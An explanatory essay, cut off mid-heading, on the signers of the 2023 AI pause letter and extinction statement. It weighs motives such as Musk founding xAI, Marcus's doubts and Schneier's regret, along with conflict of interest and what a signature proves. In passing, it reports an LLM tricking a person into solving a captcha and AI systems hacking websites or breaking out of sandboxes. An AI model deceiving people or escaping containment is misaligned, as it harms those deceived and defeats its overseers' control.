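# Why people signed the 2023 AI risk letters, and what they stood to gain

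## The two letters, and what a signature can show

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofits published short warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and collected signatures for them. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), led by the physicist Max Tegmark, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists and researchers called the two texts the pause letter and the extinction statement.

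Both letters became famous largely because of who signed them. Some signers ran or were starting companies that built the kind of systems the letters warned about, and others doubted part of the text they had signed. Five signers show how much the reasons for signing can differ. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement while running three of the leading AI laboratories.

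### What the signers put their names to

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. FLI wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. FLI's requests to policymakers included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

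FLI gave broad grounds for all this. It asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, automate away fulfilling jobs, or build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them. It also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied that "that point is now."

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean any training run above a set amount of computation. FLI staff had written the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI did not expect them to agree with all of it. It even told readers they could still think of artificial general intelligence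 (AGI) as hype. AGI is a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Counts of the pause letter's signatures vary by date and source. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 30,000. Some early names were false, because someone shared the letter on social media before FLI's embargo ended and pranksters added other people's names; FLI then tightened its checks. The South African technology site htxt gave a count of 31,810 when it reported on the extinction statement. FLI's own counter showed the same number in August 2026, so the counter seems to have stopped. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, an interview study of early signers, reported over 50,000 within two months, which does not match the counter and may include names that FLI had not verified.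 About 31,800 by the middle of 2023 is the safer figure.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of publication, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff verified each signer by email or personal contact. A week later, the center counted signers from more than two dozen countries.

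A preamble explains the statement's purpose, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it is more than twice as long as the statement itself. CAIS thought that experts found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that many of them were worried, meaning that each person knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their concerns only in private.

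Hendrycks wanted the statement to be short so that experts could sign together even if they disagreed about which risks mattered or what to do about them. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that in a longer text "people might object to small details". A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the general point that the more a text says, the more likely it is that someone whose name the organisers want will disagree with it.

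The two texts place very different demands on a signer. A laboratory head who signed the pause letter would have publicly agreed to hold back the company's next large model. The same person could sign the extinction statement without changing anything at work, because it contains no policy. Meyer suspected that this was "no doubt a big draw" for the laboratory heads. The lists of signers differ accordingly. The leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind were missing from the pause letter, as htxt noted, and Musk was missing from the extinction statement when it came out. Bengio and Russell signed both.

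The texts also differ in how much a reader can infer from a signature. The pause letter combines a diagnosis, a demand and a programme of regulation, and a signer might care about only one of them. Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the early signers they heard from had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. The extinction statement makes only one claim, so it is clearer what a signer endorsed, but the claim is loose enough that someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent and someone who puts it at fifty could both honestly sign.

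### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Suspicion of the signers tends to draw on two ideas, conflict of interest and regulatory capture, and they describe different things.

Medicine has a well-developed account of conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, use the US Institute of Medicine's definition, which is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a "secondary interest" will unduly influence professional judgment about a "primary interest". For a doctor testing a drug, the primary interest is the health of patients and the secondary one might be a fee from the manufacturer. A person can therefore have a conflict of interest and behave impeccably, and *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states explicitly that a conflict can exist without any particular behaviour. Applied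 to an open letter, the term means that a signer stands to gain from the position they take in public, whether or not they take it for that reason.

Bero and Grundy count only some interests as conflicts of interest. Their tests include whether other people rely on the person's judgment, whether the person could in principle give the interest up, and whether it pushes judgment in a consistent direction. Shares in a company usually meet these tests. A scientist's training or attachment to a theory does not, because scientists can't give up their education. The desire for fame doesn't push judgment in a consistent direction, since a researcher may find fame on either side of a dispute. By this standard, the head of an AI company has a conflict of interest, while an academic who has argued for years about the limits of LLMs has only an interest in the debate. The laboratory heads also meet the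 reliance test reasonably well, since CAIS listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists", so readers may treat them as experts (Altman appears under "Other Notable Figures").

The test of direction is harder to apply. Money from a drug company biases people towards the company's drug, so readers know which way to correct. It is much less clear whether a stake in an AI company would lead its owner to overstate or understate the risk of extinction. Talk of extinction might frighten customers and bring on strict regulation, but it might also advertise how powerful the product is or give the speaker a say in the rules. Anyone who says that the laboratory heads signed for gain should therefore explain how they would gain.

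Regulatory capture is one such account. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, use the term when an industry co-opts regulation so that it puts private welfare above public welfare. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* defines corporate capture similarly and applies it to the public story about AI as well as to the rules. Captured rules may be weak, but they may also be strict in a way that large firms can afford and small rivals cannot, which makes a company's request for regulation hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that industry participation is an important part of making policy, so participation alone is not capture.

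A signer can have a conflict of interest, which is a fact about their situation, but capture happens to rules. Signing a sentence that contains no policy therefore cannot amount to capture. At most, it could help bring capture about. Finding out whether it did requires looking at which rules the signers later sought and whom those rules favoured.

### Belief, gain and truth

Critics in 2023 often raised three separate questions together: whether a signer believed the text, whether the signer stood to gain by signing it, and whether the text is true. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also included the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. VentureBeat quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that the pause letter "further fuels AI hype" and that he suspected it would benefit the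 companies it was meant to regulate. His remark about hype concerns the truth of the text, while his suspicion about who benefits could be correct even if every word of the letter were true.

Whether people gain from a warning, whether they believe it, and whether it is true are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A smoke alarm manufacturer who warns that house fires kill people profits from the warning, probably believes it, and is right. A sincere person with nothing to gain may be badly wrong. Meyer separated these questions better than most. He thought the vagueness of the extinction statement suited the laboratory heads, but he also accepted that the risk might exist, though he was sceptical.

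Inferring that a claim is false from the motives of those who make it also leads to absurdity, because people on both sides have interests. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) does not discuss the signers' motives and argues that policymakers should give most of their attention to more urgent problems than extinction. Under the article, Brookings discloses that Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, is an unrestricted donor, and adds that the donation did not influence the findings. If a financial link were enough to refute a claim, the laboratory heads' stakes would show that extinction is not a global priority, and Meta's donation would show that it is. The Brookings argument has to be judged on its evidence, which readers can assess without knowing who the donors are. Part of that evidence is now out of date, since the slowdown in AI progress that the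 article cited did not last.

### How much a motive takes away

A motive does matter to a signature as testimony. A signature is evidence that someone believes a text only so far as believers are likelier to sign than non-believers are. One can put this in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

odds of belief after signing = odds of belief before × (chance that a believer signs ÷ chance that a non-believer signs)

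Suppose, using invented numbers, that believers sign with probability 0.8 and non-believers with nothing to gain sign with probability 0.05. A signature then multiplies the odds that the signer is a believer by 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. An observer who began at even odds ends at 16 to 1, or about 94%.

If non-believers have a business reason to sign, and therefore sign with probability 0.4, the multiplier drops to 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and the same observer moves from 50% to only about 67%. The motive removes most of the signature's force as evidence, but the signature still points towards belief. If non-believers signed as often as believers, the multiplier would be 1 and the observer would stay at 50%. A signature would be evidence of *disbelief* only if non-believers were more likely to sign than believers, which is a much stronger claim than that they have something to gain.

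The starting estimate matters as much as the multiplier. If an observer first gave the signer only a 20% chance of believing the text, the signature would raise that to 80% with the multiplier of 16 and to 33% with the multiplier of 2. The natural guide to the starting estimate is what the person said and did before anyone asked for a signature. For a signer with a business motive, that record may well be better evidence than the signature.

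The wording of a letter also affects how strongly a signature indicates belief. Suppose a letter asks laboratory heads for a large sacrifice, so that only one believer in ten signs it and one non-believer in a hundred. Few of them will sign, but each signature multiplies the odds that the signer is a believer by 10, which takes an undecided observer from 50% to about 91%. Hendrycks's short sentence won over people who would have balked at a longer text, but each signature was weaker evidence because signing was also easy for anyone who did not mean it.

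A signer's sincere belief is good evidence for the text only if the signer's judgment is good. A conflict of interest can distort that judgment too, without any lying, and the Institute of Medicine's definition is about influence on judgment. Bero and Grundy report that industry funding tilts study results towards the sponsor's product even when the methods meet high standards. A laboratory head might sincerely believe in the danger and also believe that the world is safer with that laboratory leading the field, partly because the second belief is comfortable.

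Still, ignoring a signature on these grounds only removes one piece of evidence for the claim, without adding any against it. For the extinction statement the loss is modest, because more than 340 names remain without Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, many of them professors with no AI company to promote. Those names don't represent hundreds of independent judgments, though. CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and it spread from there to the laboratories, so some later signers may have been following earlier ones.

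## Gary Marcus and other signers who doubted parts of the text

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, signed the pause letter although he thought LLMs had little to do with AGI. Within days he conceded that critics who complained of hype in the letter had a point. He publicly explained his reasons at the time, so readers don't have to infer them from his later career.

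### Why Marcus signed

In late March 2023, Marcus published a newsletter post, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, in reply to people who suspected that he had changed his mind. Readers who knew him as a sceptic were surprised that he had just publicised Hinton's remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Marcus said his beliefs had not changed. He still agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that LLMs are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not see machines that rapidly improve themselves as an immediate possibility.

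In the near term, Marcus feared what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI. He distinguished it from "AGI risk", by which he meant superintelligent machines beyond human control. Mediocre AI is software like GPT-4 that often gets things wrong but is widely used, and that companies connect to other software and to the outside world. Marcus argued that intelligence has never been the main ingredient of disaster. In his view, ordinary people have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history because they had power, which often comes down to access, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

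LLMs were getting that access quickly. Marcus pointed to Adept.AI, which had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software tool, even though they tend to make things up. He also cited OpenAI's observation that an LLM could trick a person into solving a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. Another source he cited was a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, expected LLMs to help with fraud, propaganda and terrorism.

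Marcus thought that even mediocre AI could be very dangerous. In his view, terrorism assisted by LLMs could conceivably lead to nuclear war or to the release of pathogens worse than covid-19, and "many, many people could die". He distinguished risks more by their cause than by their size. He gave no probability for any of this, except to say that it was not zero.

Marcus also had a longer-term reason. He wanted people to treat LLMs as a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. Someone who thinks AGI is far off can still be alarmed that society is handling LLMs badly.

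After the letter became public, Marcus wrote a second post, *The Open Letter Controversy*. He said he had signed the letter "imperfect as it may be", and that promoting it had brought him his most viewed tweet, with over five million views, and an immense amount of criticism. Much of the criticism was about FLI and Musk. Marcus replied that most signers had nothing to do with FLI and that readers should judge the letter by its contents. He thought the real news was that people who were not natural allies had signed together, such as himself and Bengio, who had held a heated public debate in 2019. He called concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" legitimate, but denied that they weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were already releasing on an unprecedented scale.

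Asking readers to ignore who wrote a letter but be impressed by who signed it is somewhat inconsistent, but defensible. An organisation's reputation is a poor guide to whether its argument is good, whereas agreement between two people who usually disagree is some evidence that it is, because they are unlikely to share the same bias. But judging the letter by its contents also means judging the passages Marcus found hyped, which is a problem for him.

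### Does his position hold together?

Doubters could sign despite FLI's passage about nonhuman minds that might one day replace people. FLI had asked whether anyone should build such minds, and a person can answer "no" while believing that nobody will be able to for decades. Not every reading of the letter centered on this passage, either. WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, put lost jobs and misinformation first.

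Marcus's reasons are harder to reconcile with the letter's main demand. FLI's pause applied to *training* new systems, but the danger Marcus described came from *deploying* systems no better than GPT-4. Even if every laboratory had complied fully, GPT-4 would have stayed online, and companies could have kept connecting it to whatever they liked. Marcus himself stressed, as a point in the letter's favour, that it did not call for a ban on GPT-4.

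In a radio interview, *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says*, McCarty Carino (2023) suggested to Marcus that he was more concerned about what already existed than about future developments. He agreed that he was more worried about malicious people than malicious machines, and said he expected the 2024 US election to be "a train wreck". He argued for the letter on the grounds that society had no regulation in place and needed "a little time" to work some out. A few weeks later, in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus added that by endorsing the letter he was also supporting the research that FLI wanted on making AI trustworthy and reliable.

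Marcus had good reasons to back the letter's research agenda and proposed regulations, but a weaker, indirect reason to back the pause. By the time Semafor published *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, six months after the letter, companies and consumers were adopting AI even faster. Marcus feared this trend, and a halt to training would not have stopped it directly.

Some of the letter's critics held views close to those of some signers. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told McCarty Carino's programme that she agreed with some of the letter's policy ideas but not with its "unhinged AI hype", and that people should focus on risks that had already become apparent. Marcus gave many of the same risks as his reasons for signing. Both objected to the hype, and they differed mainly over whether to support the letter despite it.

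Marcus signed the pause letter despite his doubts, but he did not sign the extinction statement. In an AFP interview that the Taipei Times carried in June 2023, he said he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He could imagine someone using AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. He also asked why signers who were building AGI were working on it at all if they really believed in existential risk.

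His refusal makes his earlier signature more informative, because it shows that he did not sign every alarming text about AI. The scenario he doubted was the extinction statement's only subject, but it was one of many items in the pause letter.

### What Marcus stood to gain

Marcus had interests of his own. The Taipei Times reported that he had founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber later acquired. He co-wrote *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book whose subtitle includes the phrase "we can trust", and he advertised a forthcoming podcast at the end of both March posts. In the post where he linked the letter's research priorities to his book's argument, he also asked philanthropists to support an international AI agency he had proposed in a TED talk.

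Under Bero and Grundy's tests, the book sales and donations would count, but Marcus's preference for AI built on explicit symbols over neural networks would not, even though a pause in scaling up LLMs might well have helped the research he favours.

His reputation also depended on LLMs having serious limits. When several prominent people expressed doubts about LLMs later that year, Marcus admitted in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (2023) that he found it "more than a little bit vindicating". This gave him a reason to call LLMs unreliable, but not an obvious reason to endorse a letter that might convince readers AGI was near, an effect a colleague had warned him about. He no doubt welcomed the attention. But Fortune (2025) dates his warnings about the limits of LLMs to 2019, long before anyone asked him to sign the letter, so there is little reason to think the letter gave him new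 opinions.

### Marcus on slowing down in 2025 and 2026

Marcus does not seem to have published a reassessment of the 2023 letter, but he has returned to the idea of a pause. In May 2025 he still thought generative AI was too flawed to be transformative, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). That judgment has held up badly, and worse than his argument about access, because systems built around LLMs have become far more capable.

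In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called in September for a public boycott and for a pause in building, "or at least deploying", what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He does not want a permanent ban. He wrote that companies should also stop giving such systems internet access until researchers have better answers. He contrasted them with search engines and route planners, which have never unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment where developers test software.

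This pause fits his reasons much better than FLI's did, because it covers deployment and access as well as training. His view of extinction has hardly changed. He thinks people are too widely spread and too resilient for machines to wipe them out, and says "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", using p(doom) to mean the probability that AI destroys humanity. He insists that the issue is that the machines are too unreliable, not that they are "too smart".

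Yet Marcus wrote the essay in response to a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus conceded that some warnings of this kind might be marketing, but still treated them as grounds for action. He was again siding with people whose main fear he does not share. This time he could ask for changes to the wording, and he endorsed one proposal on condition that "catastrophic" replaced "existential".

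Marcus has also lost faith in the US government. He recalled being optimistic when he testified in the Senate in 2023, but nothing substantial had come to a vote since. A month after the boycott essay, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he thought neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough.

### What other early signers said

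Unlike Marcus, most signers of the pause letter had no newsletter in which to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers for their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer with a link to MIT, offering each a 30-minute interview or a short form. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The participants included retired academics, law professors and chief executives, and were spread across five continents.

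Some of them doubted that a pause would happen and also thought it was the wrong step. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

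Struckman and Kupiec sorted the motives they heard into four aims. The most widely shared was to slow AI development, which every signer they heard from thought was moving too fast. Some also wanted to give developers an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said the letter "gives some cover to companies", which might otherwise fear falling behind less careful rivals. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists stand in the way.

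Others wanted to influence regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. The fourth aim, alerting the public, explains the two strangest signatures, those of Baeza-Yates and Vardi. Baeza-Yates saw that the prominent names gave the letter "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He worried about "the clear and present danger", which for him included political polarisation, phishing and lost jobs.

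People with very different fears also shared this aim. James Koppel, who worries most about existential risk, would not build a system with even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy if the letter drew attention to risks and regulation, even though the moratorium failed.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed. They admit to a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias". They heard only from signers, so the paper has no evidence about people who shared the worries but declined to sign. Signers with reservations may also have been keener to reply, to explain themselves. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, after a month of public criticism, when signers might have wanted to distance themselves from the letter.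 The true share of doubters among early signers could therefore be lower than the paper suggests. But the doubters were real, and the participants read and approved how the paper represents them.

If this pattern is at all common, a signature is stronger evidence for some beliefs than for others. Signing the pause letter was good evidence that someone thought AI was moving too fast, but poor evidence that they expected machines to replace humanity, because people who did not expect this also signed, with no business motive.

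### Bengio and Schneier

Yoshua Bengio's doubts about the pause letter were milder. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained in April 2023 that he had signed to alert the public. He would probably not have signed a year earlier, he said, but AI had since advanced faster than he expected, and competition after ChatGPT might push companies to abandon transparency. He saw only a "slim" hope that the companies would slow down. He thought the likely danger was people misusing powerful tools, and said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, because harm to people alive today is more tangible.

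Marcus could have said much of this, but Bengio went on to sign the extinction statement. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that he had signed another FLI text. His 2023 explanation is a good guide to why he signed then, but is less reliable for what he came to believe.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert and writer, signed the extinction statement, but two days after it came out he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023): "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as risks worth taking seriously without panic, and he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a very low bar. Then he saw the headlines, which were all about extinction. He conceded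 that he should have focused on that word, and added that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

Schneier signed the one-sentence statement but disagreed with its central word, "extinction". The journalists had read the statement correctly, since a call to mitigate the risk of extinction from AI implies that there is one. But the preamble that DW quoted referred only to people who take some of AI's "most severe risks seriously", and that does describe Schneier. By October 2023 his website, Schneier on Security (2023), carried an essay complaining that a powerful technology elite was boosting "doomsaying" about AI.

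Schneier also quoted the philosopher Seth Lazar, the data scientist Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signers of the extinction statement believed runaway AI was still a way off. This was their opinion, not a survey result. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) had listed Lazar among the philosophers who signed the pause letter, which Narayanan had attacked. Two months after that letter, Lazar and Narayanan were writing together about what a list of signers leaves out.

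### Partial agreement on a list of names

A list of signers does not show how Vardi's position differed from Koppel's. Struckman and Kupiec complain that the public put nearly all the signers into one "letter supporter" category, although the experts' names gave the letter its credibility. Someone who signs because they want regulation therefore also lends authority to the passages about machines replacing people, and readers have no way to discount it. A reader who commented on the second of Marcus's posts thought this had happened to Marcus, and that his association with FLI had obscured the nuance of his position.

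The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that many of the signers "probably agree with each other about little else", and he called in the post's full title for "a coherent reason". People who want a pause for different reasons will disagree about when it may end. Marcus would want proof of reliability, while someone afraid of superintelligence might find a reliable system even more frightening. Marcus had presented this diversity as a strength, and it is one, but only in support of the general conclusion that AI should slow down.

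Bengio replied that signing a letter on one subject does not bind anyone to the other signers' statements. That is a good answer to guilt by association, but it doesn't address disagreement with the letter itself. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, addressed that more directly, telling Struckman and Kupiec that "obviously you don't agree with everything" in such a document. He weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs. This is a sensible way to decide, since anyone who demanded full agreement could sign almost nothing written by someone else. But readers see only the signature, and those who took it as agreement with the letter would have been about right on Rosman's views and wrong on Vardi's for almost every line.

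The best remedy is for signers to publish their reasons, as Marcus, Bengio and Schneier did, though few people who see a famous name on a list will look for a blog post. The problem came up again in July 2026, when staff at several AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support international work on tools to "pace" AI development. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such a strong consensus was a warning to pay attention to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, drawing on conversations with many of the signers, told the magazine that they "don't want a pause".

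## Elon Musk, who signed while founding xAI

Marcus and most of the other doubters explained themselves soon after they signed. Elon Musk, the most famous name on the pause letter, didn't disclose that he had already registered his own AI company. The public learned of it only about two weeks after the letter made the news, and many critics concluded that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up.

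### The order of events

Musk signed the FLI letter within three weeks of X.AI Corporation's founding. A Nevada business filing lists him as the company's director and gives 9 March 2023 as its founding date, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, an AFP report. FLI dated its letter 22 March, and the text refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, so he must have signed after the company was founded. He had signed by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) published *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

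Reporters found the filing in mid-April. By then Musk had reportedly hired engineers and bought thousands of the expensive processors needed to train AI. eNCA linked the processors to a project at Twitter, which he owned, while the Financial Times linked them to a new startup and said he was seeking money for it from investors in Tesla and SpaceX. He launched xAI publicly on 12 July with a founding team of twelve men, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, was the company's adviser.

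Musk incorporated xAI before he signed the letter, but some later coverage reverses the order. The Verge's live trial report, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, says he signed shortly before incorporating the company. If so, he might have asked for a pause, seen that nobody would stop, and only then decided to compete. The filing rules this out as a full account, although registering a company is cheap and he could still have dropped the plan in March.

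### What Musk gave the Future of Life Institute

Musk had supported FLI, the letter's publisher, for years. In January 2015 FLI announced that he would give $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The money seems to have arrived in instalments, since FLI's tax filings show contributions from all donors of only $2.1 million in 2015 and about $12.8 million over the five years to 2019 (ProPublica, *Future Of Life Institute*). If the whole $10 million went through FLI's accounts, Musk supplied most of its income in that period.

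In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave FLI another $4 million. In *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, Alexander (2022) used the foundation's tax filing to report the grant, and noted that Musk was an adviser to FLI. The copy of the filing on Intellispect describes the grant's purpose only in general terms, as research and initiatives for "safeguarding life".

But by then Musk was a minor donor. FLI received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, and his grant was about 0.6% of that. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a huge gift that year, and Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists him as its largest donor by far. In 2022, the last full year before the letter, FLI recorded only $21,898 in total contributions. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* originally described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary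 donor, but Reuters later corrected this to "a major donor".

These figures make it unlikely that FLI wrote the letter to please a donor it depended on. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. FLI now refuses money from companies trying to build AGI, and names Musk's SpaceXAI as an example.

The donations are also some evidence of what Musk believed. He promised the $10 million eight years before he had an AI company to protect, and although the sum was small for a man of his wealth, it was a bigger commitment than signing a letter.

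### What a pause would have done for xAI

Tegmark told Reuters on 31 March that the accusation that Musk was trying to hold back his competitors was "quite hilarious". But Musk did not yet appear to be a competitor then, and reporters only found the filing two weeks later.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, made the charge more carefully in July. He praised Musk as a great entrepreneur but told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who called for a pause while speeding up his own work. That complaint could be fair even if Musk had no plan to hold back his rivals. Hoffman had an interest too, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, another AI startup, and had sat on OpenAI's board.

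A pause would have helped a newcomer catch up. The Future of Life Institute wanted to stop only training runs beyond GPT-4, which it said affected "a very small pool of actors". A company with no model could have kept hiring, buying processors and training systems up to GPT-4's level while the leaders could not train anything larger. If a newcomer needed eighteen months to match GPT-4, a six-month pause would have cut the time the leaders had to move ahead from eighteen months to twelve.

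Musk was asking for a sacrifice that his own company was in no position to make. A six-month pause starting on 22 March would have ended in late September. xAI released its first model, Grok, to a group of testers in early November, around the time of the British government's AI summit, according to GZERO Media. Founding xAI did not break the letter's terms, because FLI had not asked anyone to stop starting companies or buying chips.

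The benefit of a pause to Musk would have been limited. Asked about other countries, FLI argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and the leading companies could have used the time to improve their products and plan the next training run. FLI also wanted regulation, such as tracking of computing power, which could have lasted far longer than six months and would also have applied to a company assembling thousands of processors. If Musk had wanted only to slow OpenAI down, he could have supported a proposal with fewer drawbacks for himself.

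A bigger problem with the suspicion that Musk signed to catch up is that this would have worked only if a pause happened, and he says he never expected one.

### Musk's three explanations

Musk first explained why he signed in June 2023, at the VivaTech conference in France. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he had wanted to state "for the record" that he thought there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). At the same event, he called for strong regulation and warned of a possible catastrophe, but said AI would most likely turn out well.

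Musk's low expectations are poor evidence of bad faith. Tegmark told Semafor that he never expected an immediate pause either, and that he wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Most of the signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec were similarly pessimistic, though unlike Musk, they had no competing company to build once the request failed. If Musk expected the letter to be ignored, he is less likely to have signed it to hold back rivals, but he also gave up very little by signing, so his signature is weaker evidence that he was willing to stop.

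In July, as xAI launched, Musk said he would have liked a pause but that it did not seem realistic. He thought the field needed a third competitor beside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. These remarks are consistent with what he said in June if he had already given up on a pause when he registered the company in March. The March registration also rules out the possibility that he tried the letter first and turned to competition when it failed.

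Musk gave the third explanation in court, almost three years later. He had sued OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had obtained $38 million in donations from him by promising a nonprofit and had then enriched themselves through a for-profit company. During cross-examination in late April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it. This wording comes from The Verge's account. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) and the local news site Piedmont Exedra covered the cross-examination but did not report this exchange.

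This is a weak answer to Savitt's question. Whether a letter is binding has no bearing on whether its readers should know who stands to gain from it. A non-binding letter works only by persuading people, and FLI's did so partly through its signers' names, so an undisclosed interest mattered more than it would have in a contract. The hundreds of other signers also could not disclose xAI for him. But Musk was answering an opposing lawyer in a lawsuit about something else and may have been playing down the letter, so his statements from 2023 are a better guide to what he thought then.

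When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the jury should hear expert testimony on extinction because "we all could die", the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said it was "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field. Piedmont Exedra reports the remark in slightly different words, and adds that she told Molo, "I believe that you believe that." The exchange took place before the jury came in, during an argument about evidence. She excluded testimony about extinction and said that the trial was not about AI safety.

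Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. Because the ruling was about timing, the court never decided whether OpenAI had wronged him, let alone why he had signed a letter in 2023.

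### His record before and after the letter

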